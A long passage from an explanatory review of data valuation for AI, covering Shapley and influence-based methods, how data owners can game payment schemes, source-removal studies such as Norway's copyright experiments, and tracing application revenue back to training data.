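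The test used Llama3-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights, and a billion tokens of web text. The stored gradients filled 3.5 terabytes. At the reported speed, computing them takes one graphics processor about 59 hours, and comparing them with 256 outputs takes under two hours. The best earlier method would have needed 11,300 hours.

Llama 3's actual pretraining data was about 15,000 times as large. At the prices Choe and colleagues quote ($4 an hour for a processor and $0.03 an hour for a terabyte of storage), the same procedure would cost about $3.5 million in computing, plus about $14 million a year to store the gradients. A large developer could afford that, but it would be hard to justify just to split small royalties.

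Accuracy is harder to judge. On three small models, Choe and colleagues checked the scores by retraining up to 1,800 times, and LoGra did slightly worse than the slow method and better than the other fast ones. For the large models, they could only inspect the results. When Llama 3 wrote about a product for manipulating dreams, LoGra ranked an article on inducing lucid dreams as the most valuable text, which is encouraging. With a weaker model, Pythia-1.4B, the top texts often had no visible connection to the output. Without a correction, LoGra also tended to pick unusual texts with very large gradients, whatever the question.

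**Forward passes only.** Computing gradients requires a backward pass through the model, which is slow. Deng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *For-Value*, do without it when the aim is to choose examples for fine-tuning. They run the pretrained model over the candidate examples and over some validation examples, and compare every token in one with every token in the other:

score = Σ (similarity of the two prediction errors) × (similarity of the two internal representations)

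An example scores highly if it would correct a mistake that the model also makes on the validation examples, in a similar context.

On text tasks, For-Value found at least 98.9% of the training examples of the same type as a given query, while a method that used the representations alone found between 15% and 56%. Being of the same type is only a proxy for being useful. A second test used For-Value to select data for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on the 5% of examples it ranked highest gave 48.3% accuracy, compared with 47.8% for the full set and 42.8% for the best rival method. Scoring took 0.3 hours instead of 1.4 to 2.4. The accuracy result is too favourable, however, because the test questions were also the validation examples used to select the data.

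Deng and colleagues ran a more convincing experiment on medical questions. They corrupted 40% of 5,000 training examples, scored all 5,000 against a separate clean set of the same size, and tested the models on five other sets of medical questions. Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring 10% raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 62.4%, while the best competing method reached 60.3%. The method doesn't apply to pretraining, because it assumes the model already represents language well. It also scores each example separately, so an exact copy gets the same score as the original.

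**Local Shapley.** Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Local Shapley*, keep the retraining but do much less of it. Many models base each prediction on a small part of the training data. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, classifies a handwritten digit by looking at the most similar digits it has stored. For each test case, the method

1. finds the records that can affect the prediction
2. draws random combinations from those records only
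3. trains a model once on each distinct combination, and uses the result for every test case to which it applies.

For handwritten digits, this took 0.9 million training runs instead of 1.1 billion, and less than two minutes instead of 59 hours. Training a nearest-neighbour model takes very little computation, which makes a million runs possible. Across four types of model, the correlation with Shapley values from ordinary sampling was between 0.516 and 0.839. For digits, the correlation rose to 0.901 when each prediction could draw on 20 records instead of 10.

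A correlation of 0.5 would be worrying if the values determined payments, but it seems to matter less for choosing data. The best 10% of the digits by local value gave 70% accuracy, compared with 60% for the best 10% by the ordinary estimate, which is supposed to be the standard. One explanation is that the ordinary estimate contains a lot of noise from records that have no effect on the prediction. Yang and colleagues also compared their method with Wang and colleagues' on a network that classifies linked documents. They found that valuing records in a single run was faster but matched retraining less closely and was worse for choosing data. None of their tests involved a language model, where it is much less clear which records could affect an answer.

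Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Coalitions*, take a different shortcut. They sort the data into clusters, divide the credit between the clusters, and then divide each cluster's share among its members. They report calculations up to 100 times faster, including on 45 million records showing which online advertisements people clicked. The result only approximates a Shapley value because some of the total credit is lost in these divisions.

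Researchers have checked some methods against exact or repeated retraining, but only on small models. The methods that run on large models have mostly passed weaker tests, such as whether the top-ranked texts look relevant. There is therefore only indirect evidence that any of these methods measures what a dataset contributes to a commercial language model.

### Choosing data by score

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) notes that Data Shapley is increasingly a standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in areas such as healthcare. *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026), a workshop paper, proves that scoring every record and keeping the best ones can go arbitrarily badly, even if the scores are exact and more data never hurts.

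Choosing the records with the highest Shapley values can work badly when a dataset contains near-duplicates. Suppose a developer can keep only 3 of 12 records, which form four groups of three duplicates. One record from a group provides that group's full benefit, which is 10 for group A and 9 for each of B, C and D. The three copies in a group share the credit equally, so each record in A has a Shapley value of 3.33 and every other record has a value of 3. A developer who keeps the three records with the highest values gets three copies from A, worth 10 in total, while one record each from A, B and C would be worth 28.

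With 101 such groups of 100 records and room for only 100 records, the top 100 are still worth 10, while the best choice is worth 901. Leave-one-out can't guide the choice because removing one copy never changes the value, so every record scores zero. Picking at random among the tied records works fairly well in this example, but badly if most records belong to groups of little value. Giving better odds to records with higher Shapley values doesn't solve this, because many groups of little value can together get most of the picks.

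A developer can avoid this by choosing one record at a time and recalculating what each remaining record would add. After the first copy of A, the other copies add nothing, so the next pick comes from another group. If records never become more useful as the collection grows, this procedure achieves at least 63% of the best possible result. But each pick requires a new round of model evaluations, which the scores were meant to avoid.

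The assumption of diminishing usefulness can also fail. Suppose a model has to learn the temperature above which a machine breaks down. A reading just below the limit and one just above it may be of little use separately, but together they locate the limit almost exactly. A method that looks for the best single addition could miss both. The paper constructs such a case, in which no valuation method comes within a fixed fraction of the best choice. It recommends removing duplicates first, making sure the collection covers the whole subject, and only then using scores. This is sensible, but it means the scores work best after someone has already done much of the selection.

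### Owners who split or copy their data

When scores determine payments, data owners have a reason to manipulate them. The simplest way is to pose as several owners, which Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call a shell company attack in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*.

Suppose two owners, A and B, each have two equally good records. The model scores 12 with one record, 17 with two, 19 with three and 20 with four. If each owner counts as one participant, each gets 10. If B then registers a second company and gives it one of the records, there are three participants. A adds 17 if it comes first, 7 if second (19 − 12) and 3 if last (20 − 17), which averages 9. B's two companies together get the other 11.

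B gains because small contributors receive more credit when they arrive early, and B now has two chances to arrive early. Lee and colleagues prove that splitting raises an owner's expected total whenever returns diminish quickly at first and then more and more slowly, as they usually do on learning curves.

They also tried it with an image generator they had fine-tuned on 30 logo pictures from each of four brands. They then split Google's and Sprite's pictures into two groups each, without changing the pictures. Google and Sprite now received larger shares than Vodafone, even for images made with the prompt "A logo by Vodafone".

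Lee and colleagues calculate the Shapley value of every record and give each owner the sum for its records. In the example, every record is worth 5, so A and B get 10 each no matter how many companies they register. They prove that this is the only rule that keeps the four axioms, in a form suited to groups, and also leaves an owner's share unchanged when others regroup their data. Calculating a value for every record takes a lot of computation, but their approximation needs far fewer model evaluations.

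The same rule helps researchers who value groups for other reasons. In a study of 442 diabetes patients, Lee and colleagues grouped the records by different combinations of age, sex and body mass index. The ordinary group method ranked young, middle-aged and old patients each as the most valuable age group under at least one grouping, while summed values always ranked the young first.

Copying is a harder problem because its effect on an owner's share depends on how the datasets interact. In the X, Y, Z example, an owner who entered both X and its copy Y would get 11.33, slightly less than the 12 from entering X alone. But if X and another dataset W are substitutes that score 10 each and 12 together, each gets 6. Entering a copy of X as well would raise its owner's total to 7.33 and reduce W's share to 4.67. More text of the same kind is mostly a substitute for existing text, so copying will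 often raise an owner's share in language modelling.

Removing exact duplicates before the calculation stops owners from gaining by submitting identical copies, and Xu and colleagues' robust volume limits what copies can add. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) points out that volume offers no protection against owners who paraphrase a text or split their data. It proposes grouping copies and near-copies into one cluster before valuing anything, which a marketplace could combine with Lee and colleagues' rule. Someone still has to decide how similar two texts must be to count as the same. If the threshold is too loose, two journalists who independently reported the same event would have to share one payment.

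### Noise and the value of a single book

Noise in the underlying scores affects all these calculations. A validation set is a sample of possible questions, so if a model gets 70% of 1,000 questions right, that score has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Training adds randomness too, since the order of the data and the starting weights vary from run to run. Wang and colleagues describe values from repeated retraining as highly unstable for this reason. The problem is worse for smaller records, because leaving one out changes the score less while the noise stays the same.

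In the copyright case Kadrey v. Meta, Richard Kadrey and other authors sued over the use of their books to train Llama. Meta relied on an expert's finding that a single book changed the model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%. Meta called this no different from noise and argued that none of the books had economic value as training data on its own.

The 0.06% figure is an upper limit, not an estimate. If every book added that much, about 1,700 books would account for the whole score, and Meta used far more than that. On a test with 1,000 questions, a change of 0.06 percentage points is less than one question. The experiment could not distinguish a useful book from a useless one, so it is weak evidence that any particular book has no value.

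More importantly, removing all the books can cause a substantial loss even if removing any one of them causes a negligible loss. Suppose a model learns only from a million similar books, and its score is proportional to the number of books raised to the power 0.4, as in the earlier example with ten batches of data. The exponent is illustrative, and any other exponent below 1 would give the same pattern.

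| Books removed | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| One | 0.00004% |
| Half of them | 24% |
| Nine in ten | 60% |
| All | 100% |

As with the ten batches, the books' leave-one-out values don't add up to the total. The same is true of the duplicates X and Y, which are each worth 0 while the other stays but are worth 14 together. The Shapley value would give each book a millionth of the score, which is two and a half times its leave-one-out value but still far too little to detect.

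This example exaggerates how much a real model depends on books, because Llama also learned from web pages and code that could partly replace them. The 0.06% figure is compatible with either a large or a fairly small total contribution from books. A developer could measure that contribution by training two otherwise identical models, one with books and one with the same amount of other text. That takes two training runs instead of a million, and the difference between the models would probably be large enough to measure. Dividing the contribution among the authors would still be difficult, and paying equally per page may be at least as accurate as paying by any score that current methods could give a single book.

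## Valuing one dataset across several tasks and models

Meta's expert measured how a single book affected one model's performance on one set of benchmarks. That measurement may or may not hold when the same book is used for a different model or task. If it doesn't, valuing a widely reused dataset requires measuring its effect separately in each application and then combining the results.

### How far a score carries over

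A dataset can improve a model's performance on one task and worsen it on another. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compares models of 1.5 billion parameters, some trained on web text that excluded documents a classifier had rated as toxic. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were the worst at recognising toxic text. Toxic forum posts could therefore have a negative value for a company making a chatbot for children and a positive value for one making moderation software.

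Scores seem to carry over better between models of different sizes. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models on ten training sets and measured their losses on six tests. The training sets that worked well for a model with 57 million parameters mostly worked well for one with 760 million, although the smaller model used 175 times less computing. This was true even on some tests where the small model did no better than guessing. The smallest models, which used 370 times less computing, did not reliably predict the largest model's results on two of the six tests.

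Khaddaj and colleagues also used small models to score individual training images, and checked how well the scores predicted a large model's loss after training on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, a large photo collection, the correlation was 0.21 using the large model's own scores and 0.19 using scores from models a thousand times smaller. The small models' scores were therefore almost as predictive, but both correlations are low.

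The type of model may matter more than its size. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) found that small stand-in models remain useful if their architecture is similar to the target's, and Ghorbani and Zou's rankings of health centres changed considerably with the type of model. In *Lightweight Time Series Data Valuation on Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), however, values computed on one forecasting model identified useful data for three others with different designs. The test only checked that high-valued data did better than a random selection and low-valued data did worse, which is much easier than ranking all the data correctly.

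Tests on small models can also miss value that only larger models can use. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* compares models pretrained on web text from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, using tests from different years. Its measure of performance decay averaged 0.41 per year of mismatch between the pretraining text and the test for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only 0.08 for a 20-million-parameter model. A developer who tested fresh text only on the small model would have underestimated its value for the larger one.

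A training example's influence also depends on the stage of training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) followed 18 versions of the open Pythia models through 154 saved checkpoints each. Literature had more influence early in training, and science and mathematics had more later on. Influence here means how far an example moves the model towards its final weights, which isn't necessarily an improvement. In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) scored examples by their effect on validation loss while training small reasoning models at Meta. As midtraining went on, the influence of most examples fell to zero or below. Those examples could still be valuable to a developer training a model from scratch.

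### Adding up the applications

Because the Shapley value is linear, a dataset's value over several applications is the weighted sum of its values in each. If application t has the utility function Uₜ and the weight wₜ, then

φᵢ(w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …) = w₁φᵢ(U₁) + w₂φᵢ(U₂) + …

Suppose the earlier scores for the duplicate datasets X and Y and for dataset Z came from a chatbot, and somebody now also builds a translation tool. The tool is worth 6 to anyone who has X or Y, and Z adds nothing to its value. The 6 is split equally between X and Y, so each scores 3 for this tool.

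| Dataset | Value in the chatbot | Value in the translation tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5.67 | 3 | 8.67 |
| Y | 5.67 | 3 | 8.67 |
| Z | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 |

Z had the highest value when the chatbot was the only application, and now it has the lowest, although it contributes as much to the chatbot as before. Leave-one-out is also linear, but it would assign the datasets no value for the translation tool, because X and Y can still replace each other.

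A dataset's estimated value depends on whether the valuer adds its values across applications or averages them. With an average, X and Y would be worth 4.33 each and Z would be worth 3.33, half of what Z was worth before the translation tool existed. An average makes sense for a buyer who judges one general-purpose model by its mean accuracy, but it doesn't measure the total value of data that both applications can use at once.

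### Who sets the weights

The example counts a point in the translation tool as equal to a point in the chatbot. If a translation point were worth less than a third of a chatbot point, Z would remain the most valuable dataset, and at exactly a third all three datasets would be worth 6.67. So the owner of Z would prefer a low weight for translation, and the owners of X and Y a high one.

Weighting tasks by revenue would be natural, but it requires tracing money from each application back to the data, and many applications don't have any revenue yet. Researchers often give all tasks equal weight, as Zhao and colleagues did for code, mathematics and general knowledge. This is simple but not neutral, because splitting mathematics into algebra and geometry would double its weight relative to the other tasks.

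Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, study similar choices within a single task. Semivalues are the family of measures that includes the Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out values. Suppose an analyst fits an ordinary regression with 100 variables to 1,000 records. The method doesn't work with fewer than 100 records, so the analyst has to decide how to score smaller sets. The analyst could switch to a method that can handle them or give them the same score as no data. The final model is the same either way, but the choice can change how much credit each record gets.

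Diehl and Wilson argue that a valuer acting in bad faith can easily search the defensible scoring rules for one that favours particular contributors, and that an honest valuer has no principled way to justify any of them. Weighting several applications adds another such choice, which is especially easy to exploit because linearity lets anyone with the separate values work out the effect of any set of weights on a spreadsheet. Contributors would be safer if they agreed on the weights before anybody calculated the values.

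### When the sum doesn't work

The formula assumes that the total is a weighted sum of separate scores, which is not true if the applications compete. Suppose 4 of the translation tool's 6 in earnings come from people who used to translate with the chatbot. Having X or Y then adds only 2 to the combined total, not 6, and each of the three datasets is worth 6.67. The Shapley value can still divide this smaller total, but the valuer has to score the two applications together.

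A weighted sum also fails if customers want several abilities at once. If they pay 10 for a tutoring program good at both mathematics and writing, and nothing for one good at only one, the separate test scores don't show what either ability is worth.

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* identifies a class of utility functions for which picking the datasets with the highest Shapley values always gives the best selection. In this class, each dataset has a fixed number of points, and utility depends only on the sum of the points and rises with it. The utility functions of two tasks can each belong to this class even if their total does not, so the guarantee may not hold when choosing data for both tasks together.

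Suppose datasets A1 and A2 only help with coding, which scores 10 with one of them and 12 with both. B1 and B2 only help with translation, which scores 9 with one and 10.8 with both. The A datasets are then worth 6 each and the B datasets 5.4 each. A buyer who can afford two datasets and picks those with the highest total values would buy A1 and A2, for a combined score of 12, while A1 and B1 would give 19. If the buyer needed only coding or only translation, picking the highest-valued datasets would lead to the right purchase.

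### Merging models instead of retraining them

Calculating exact Shapley values for nine sellers requires a model for each of 511 combinations of their data. Alipour and Amiri (2026), in *Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging*, need only nine training runs. Their method, DMVM, has four steps:

1. Each seller fine-tunes the same pretrained model on its own data.
2. For each combination of sellers, the buyer receives a merged model.
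3. The buyer tests each merged model on all its tasks and averages the results with equal weights.
4. The buyer calculates Shapley values from these averages.

The merged model comes from adding up the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights:

merged weights = pretrained weights + α × Σ (seller's weights − pretrained weights)

Here α is a scaling factor that the buyer tunes. If the changes are small, adding them has roughly the same effect as training on all the data together, so merging can stand in for joint training. Alipour and Amiri prove an upper bound on the resulting error in the Shapley values, but the bound grows with the square of the number of sellers, or linearly if α shrinks as the number of sellers grows.

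The sellers don't have to reveal their data or their individual models. They mask their weights with random numbers that the buyer can remove only from the sum. They also shuffle the neurons differently for each combination of sellers, so the buyer can't subtract one merged model from another to recover a single seller's model. Because the buyer never sees a single seller's model, the calculation has to skip the smallest combinations, which adds some error.

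Alipour and Amiri tested DMVM on nine text datasets, three each for classifying reviews, recognising paraphrases and answering questions, and on ten image datasets. They treated each dataset as a seller and compared DMVM's ranking of the sellers with the ranking from full retraining on every combination. The table also shows DU-Shapley, a rival method that needs access to the pooled data because it retrains on random samples of it. A correlation of 1 would mean that a method's ranking matched the one from full retraining.

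| Number of tasks the buyer wants | Text, DMVM | Text, DU-Shapley | Images, DMVM | Images, DU-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

DMVM does nearly as well as a method that sees all the data. With nine text sellers and three tasks, it puts about 87% of the 36 pairs of sellers in the right order.

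The estimated values are less accurate than the ranking. In the same setting, the mean squared error is 0.0017, which means a typical error of about 0.04 per seller. If the score is average accuracy, that is four percentage points, while the nine sellers share at most 100 points, an average of about 11 each. Estimates this rough would be good enough for deciding whom to negotiate with but not for splitting a payment. The tests also used a very small language model.

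In DMVM, the buyer scores each merged model on each task separately, so it can reweight the tasks later without merging or testing the models again. The protocol checks that the sellers' random numbers are consistent, but not that a seller trained its model on the data it is offering, so a seller could fine-tune on better data than it intends to deliver.

### Matching the direction of training

In *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training*, Zeng, Jung and colleagues (2026) consider a buyer who has a little data for a target task, such as answering questions in Danish, and wants to know which other datasets would help. The buyer can see only a small preview of each. They define a dataset's value as specific to the task, positive or negative, and meaningful only in comparison with the other candidates. They don't assume that prices carry over between tasks or models.

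They calculate the gradient of the target data and of each preview on a pretrained model, then choose scores w that minimise

½ wᵀKw − λβᵀw

subject to a limit on the total size of the scores. βᵢ measures how well candidate i's gradient matches the target's, Kᵢⱼ measures how similar candidates i and j are to each other, and λ sets the balance between the two. The term with β rewards candidates that push the model in the right direction, and the term with K penalises paying twice for the same push.

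Suppose the target gradient is (1, 1). Two identical candidates have the gradient (1, 0.1), and a third has (0, 1). Each duplicate matches the target slightly better than the third candidate, with a β of 1.1 against 1, so a buyer who ranked them by β alone would buy both duplicates. The full method can give one duplicate a score of 1 and the third candidate a score of 0.9, and the gradients weighted by these scores sum exactly to the target.

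K doesn't depend on the target, so a buyer with several target tasks needs only a new β for each. If the limit on total size isn't reached and no candidate duplicates another, the best scores are λK⁻¹β. These are linear in β, so the scores for a mixture of tasks are the weighted sum of the scores for each task, as with the Shapley value. Once the limit is reached, the scores no longer add up this way, because a dataset bought for one application leaves less room for data for another.

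The gains in the experiments were mostly small. With Danish as the target and 25 other languages as candidates, the best selection gave 46.24% accuracy, compared with 46.15% for the best random selection. For mathematics questions in Thai, the full method reached 41.6% in its best case, compared with 39.2% without the penalty for similarity and 38.4% with random selection. On a 250-question test, the full method therefore answered about six more questions correctly than the version without the penalty.

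Zeng and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of training. They fine-tuned a model on Danish plus each of the 56 possible sets of three from eight other languages. The scores' correlation with the actual improvement was 0.396, and four of the ten highest-scoring sets were among the ten best, compared with about two expected by chance. Without the penalty, the correlation was 0.181 and not statistically significant.

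The sign of a score was more informative than its size. For Chinese, adding four languages with positive scores raised accuracy from 50.51% to 50.64%, and then adding four with negative scores lowered it to 50.49%. Language families did not always predict well which languages would help others. Indonesian, for example, scored high as an aid to many unrelated languages.

To see whether the scores transfer, Zeng and colleagues computed them on a model with one billion parameters and used them to choose fine-tuning data for models of up to 70 billion. The penalty for similarity improved the choice for every model, by 1.1 points for the largest, but this does not show that the small model's scores match those the large model would have produced. A separate test on Malayalam compared a model's own scores with scores from other models. The model's own scores led to the best selection, although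 fine-tuning on data chosen with other models' scores still worked better than fine-tuning on all the available Malayalam data.

### Removing whole sources

Developers can avoid most of these approximations by training a model with and without an entire source and testing both versions on many tasks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of this method that uses less compute. Before each large run, the developers train small models on half the established mix and half a new source. A small dataset would make up far less than half of the final mixture, so this test is probably better at showing whether a source harms the model than at measuring the source's value.

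*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* was an early large study of this kind. The researchers divided the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection, into nine sources, trained models that each left out a different source, and tested them on 27 sets of questions. The table shows how the scores changed for six of the sources.

| Source removed | Share of the collection | All questions | Academic questions | Biomedical questions |
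|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 | −5.9 | −4.6 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| OpenWeb (web pages) | 7% | −1.4 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 15% | −1.2 | −1.5 | −5.8 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2 | +2.2 | −0.9 |

Removing Common Crawl lowered scores on academic questions more than removing the academic papers did. Relative to their size, books contributed about twice as much as Common Crawl to the overall score. PubMed mattered most for biomedical questions. Code appears to have no value, but none of the tests involved programming. The figures are also noisy, because the researchers had the resources to train only one model per source. Removing social media, which made up 1% of the collection, lowered scores on web questions by 3.7 and raised scores on questions about books by 2.6.

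In newer studies, varied web text helps almost everywhere. Zhao and colleagues left out each of seven sources in turn, sampling tokens so that the largest sources wouldn't dominate, and measured the loss on test collections of code, mathematics and general knowledge. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, which contains web pages selected for educational value, raised the loss most on all three. StarCoder, a collection of code, helped with both code and mathematics, while the mathematical sources helped mainly with mathematics. Wikipedia added little outside factual knowledge. The comparison may favour FineWeb-Edu somewhat, because Zhao and colleagues used its quality filter to choose the test texts.

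*PashtoCorp* (2026), which describes a Pashto text collection, shows how much the ranking of sources can depend on the measure used. Digitised books and reports were 0.6% of the documents but supplied 35% of the vocabulary, more than any other source. However, removing the web pages worsened a model's text prediction the most, though the training runs in this comparison were very short.

More surprisingly, removing news publishers from training data had little effect on accuracy in one study's general tests. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed every website that had told AI companies' crawlers to stay away, which eliminated 8% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu. Average accuracy on ten general tests was 42.5% with these sites and 42.8% without them. It was 42.6% when they removed 1,158 news publishers as well. A likely reason is that other sites republish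 news articles. In the full collection, 0.35% of the documents shared a long passage with a New York Times article, and 0.27% still did after the filtering.

Medical publishers were harder to replace. When Fan and colleagues put these publishers' pages back for the last part of a 1.7-trillion-token training run, accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, rose from 61.4% to 63.0%. The same pages made no difference to PubMedQA accuracy in a 100-billion-token run, so a developer who had tried only the shorter run would have missed their value.

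### Copyrighted books and newspapers in Norway

Norway's culture ministry asked the National Library to measure what authors' work adds to language models, as evidence for a scheme to compensate them. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained 17 seven-billion-parameter models and tested them on 28 tasks grouped into nine skills. The basic training collection had 40 billion words, and the extended one had 82 billion, including 27 billion from restricted books and newspapers.

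The value of the additional text depended heavily on the starting point. The table shows the sum of the scores for the nine skills.

| How the model was built | Basic collection | Extended collection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 414.0 | 441.8 | 6.7% |
| From scratch, then tuned on instructions | 445.4 | 458.4 | 2.9% |
| From Mistral 7B, an existing model | 480.3 | 483.0 | 0.6% |
| From Mistral 7B, then tuned on instructions | 503.4 | 503.9 | 0.1% |

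De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that the gains with Mistral may have been small because a model that has already seen a great deal of text benefits less from more, or because Mistral's undisclosed training data already included similar material. Anyone designing a compensation scheme would have to choose which of these rows to base payments on. Even the 6.7% can't be credited entirely to the authors and newspapers, because the extended collection also had about 15 billion more words from other sources, mainly web pages and code.

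To separate the effects of each type of text, the team continued training the basic model on one type at a time. Newspapers raised the total score by 6.4% and books raised it by 3.2%, while fiction alone lowered it by 1.4%. These models trained for 10,000 more steps than the basic model, so some of the gains may come from the extra training rather than the text.

The totals also depend on weighting all nine skills equally. Newspapers added 26.4 points overall, but they added 31.2 in Norwegian language and translation and lowered the other seven skills by a combined 4.8. A buyer who needed only those seven would have been better off without newspapers. Fiction lowered the total by 5.8 points but improved the variety and readability of the model's writing by 4.7. If that skill counted 2.3 times as much as each of the others, fiction would have a positive value.

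After the team reported its results, some rights-holders objected that existing agreements didn't cover this use of their newspapers. The team therefore left out about a billion words of newspaper text and trained new versions of the basic models for release. The new versions performed about as well as the originals.

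## Tracing money from AI applications back to the data

The Norwegian experiments measured how much authors' work improves a language model's test scores, but a compensation scheme has to set payments in money. The revenue comes from customers who pay for applications at the end of the value chain. To find out what an author's text earned, a valuer has to trace those payments back through the adapted model, the foundation model and the collected dataset.

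### Following $100 backwards

Suppose a law firm pays $100 for a research assistant that runs on a fine-tuned foundation model, and the foundation model's training data included an archive of articles by 10,000 journalists. The amounts in the table are invented.

| Step | What remains of the $100 | What the valuer has to know | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | $40 | What the customer would have paid for the product without an AI model | A comparable group of customers who got that product |
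| Adapted model | $30 | What the product would have earned with the foundation model alone, before fine-tuning | Sales of a version that nobody released |
| Foundation model | $10 | How to divide the gain between data, computing power and engineering | An agreed rule, because the model needs all three |
| Dataset | 20 cents | What the archive adds to the rest of the training data | A list of that data, and a test precise enough to detect one archive |
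| Creator | 0.002 cents | Who wrote which articles, and how much each one helped | Names and licences, which often disappear when people copy data |

Each amount is a fraction of the one above it, so errors multiply. If each of the first four fractions could be off by a factor of up to 1.3 in either direction, the archive's share could be anywhere from 7 to 57 cents. The real errors are probably bigger, because current tests are bad at detecting the effect of a single book. The chain can also be longer, because developers often adapt models that others have already adapted. A watermark hidden in the weights can help prove which model an application descends from, but not how much that model contributed.

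Money is easiest to trace back to the data when an application looks up documents while it answers, because the software can log which ones it used. Training produces no such log of which data contributed to an answer. OpenMined, in *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, blames this kind of gap for much of the shortage of data. Data owners today have to support either every prediction a model might make or none, and most choose none. OpenMined wants owners to be able to choose which predictions their data supports. This would require recording whose data went into each answer, and a royalty scheme needs the same record.

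### From better predictions to more revenue

A firm can measure the top row of the table directly if it can change the data behind a product for some customers and watch what they buy. Studies often stop one step earlier, at the quality of the predictions. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, compared Amazon's sales forecasts along two dimensions, the number of products N and the number of time periods T for which a product had been on sale. In theory, the relative forecast error shrinks in proportion to

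1/√N + 1/√T

Increasing the sales history from 25 weeks to 100 would therefore cut the second term from 0.2 to 0.1, and increasing the number of products from 100 to 400 would cut the first from 0.1 to 0.05. Only the gain from a longer history appeared in Amazon's records, the finding that Jones and Tonetti cite.

The value of a better forecast depends on what the retailer does with it. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, a retailer that wants to run out of an item in only 5% of weeks needs spare stock of about 1.64 times the standard deviation of those errors. When the standard deviation falls from 100 units to 50, the retailer can hold 82 fewer units. This saves $82 a week for a bulky item that costs $1 a unit to store each week, but $8.20 for a small item that costs 10 cents.

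Advertising offers evidence closer to revenue. Many online shops install a few lines of code, called a pixel, that inform Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, when somebody buys something. Meta uses these purchases as training data to predict which of its users will buy a product, and aims the ads at them. Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, measured what this data is worth in a randomised experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers. They ran two tests on each campaign:

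- They kept the ordinary ads from a random group of users. Comparing purchases with and without the ads showed how many extra customers the campaign brought in.
- They repeated this on a small part of the campaign's traffic, with the ads aimed at people likely to click. Meta can observe clicks without any data from outside its own apps.

The median advertiser paid $38.16 for each extra customer when Meta used purchase data and $49.93, or 31% more, when it didn't. Without the data, the median campaign brought in 6.2 fewer customers per $1,000. About 90% of campaigns did worse without the data, and small advertisers lost more than large ones. Ads that used the data also brought in more long-term customers per dollar. Most of the individual tests were too small to be conclusive, so these results come from a statistical analysis of all the tests together.

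An advertiser who wants as many customers as $1,000 buys today would have to spend about $1,310 without the data, so the data is worth about $310 to that advertiser. Another advertiser earns $45 from each new customer before paying for ads. Without the data, each customer would cost more than $45 in ads, so this advertiser would stop advertising. The data is worth the profit this advertiser would lose, which is about $180 on each $1,000 it now spends.

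The experiment measured what happens when one advertiser gives up the data and everybody else keeps it, so these amounts can't be multiplied by the number of advertisers. If all of them lost it, ad prices would probably change, and some of the extra customers would have bought from a competitor anyway. Wernerfelt and colleagues also leave out Meta's profit and the value shoppers place on their privacy. Two of the four researchers worked at Meta at the time, but the company had no right to restrict publication because of the results. The experiment measures the link between data and sales very well, but it doesn't show how much of the gain should go to Meta, to the shops that installed the pixel, or to the shoppers whose purchases make up the data.

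Wernerfelt and colleagues cite three other field experiments in which firms restricted the data behind an online service, and report that the effects were economically meaningful in all three. In one, Lei, Chen and Sen studied the suggestions a search engine offers its users. They measured clicks, so converting their result into money would require knowing the revenue per click.

A foundation model developer could run the same kind of test by training a second model without one source of data and giving that model to a random group of customers. Meta only had to change a setting, but the developer would have to pay for another large training run for each source it wanted to value.

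### Credit in the order of training

Once a valuer knows the total gain, they have to divide it among the stages of the chain. The ordinary Shapley value counts every ordering of the stages, including impossible ones, such as adding a fine-tuning dataset to a model that hasn't been pretrained.

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, propose Asymmetric Data Shapley, which only considers orders consistent with how people actually made the model. The valuer sorts the contributions into stages using records such as processing logs and saved checkpoints. Everything from earlier stages stays in place, and the method averages over the possible orders within each stage. With U as the utility function, the total credit for a stage is then

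credit for stage q = U(stages 1 to q) − U(stages 1 to q − 1)

Suppose two contributors supply identical data, one for the first stage of training and one for the second. The data raises the model's score by 5 in the first stage but by only 1 in the second, because the model has already learned most of what the data can teach. Asymmetric Data Shapley credits the contributors with 5 and 1. The ordinary Shapley value credits them with 3 each if the second contributor's data would also have added 5 to an untrained model. Identical data can also receive more credit at a later stage if the model has acquired skills that make the data more useful.

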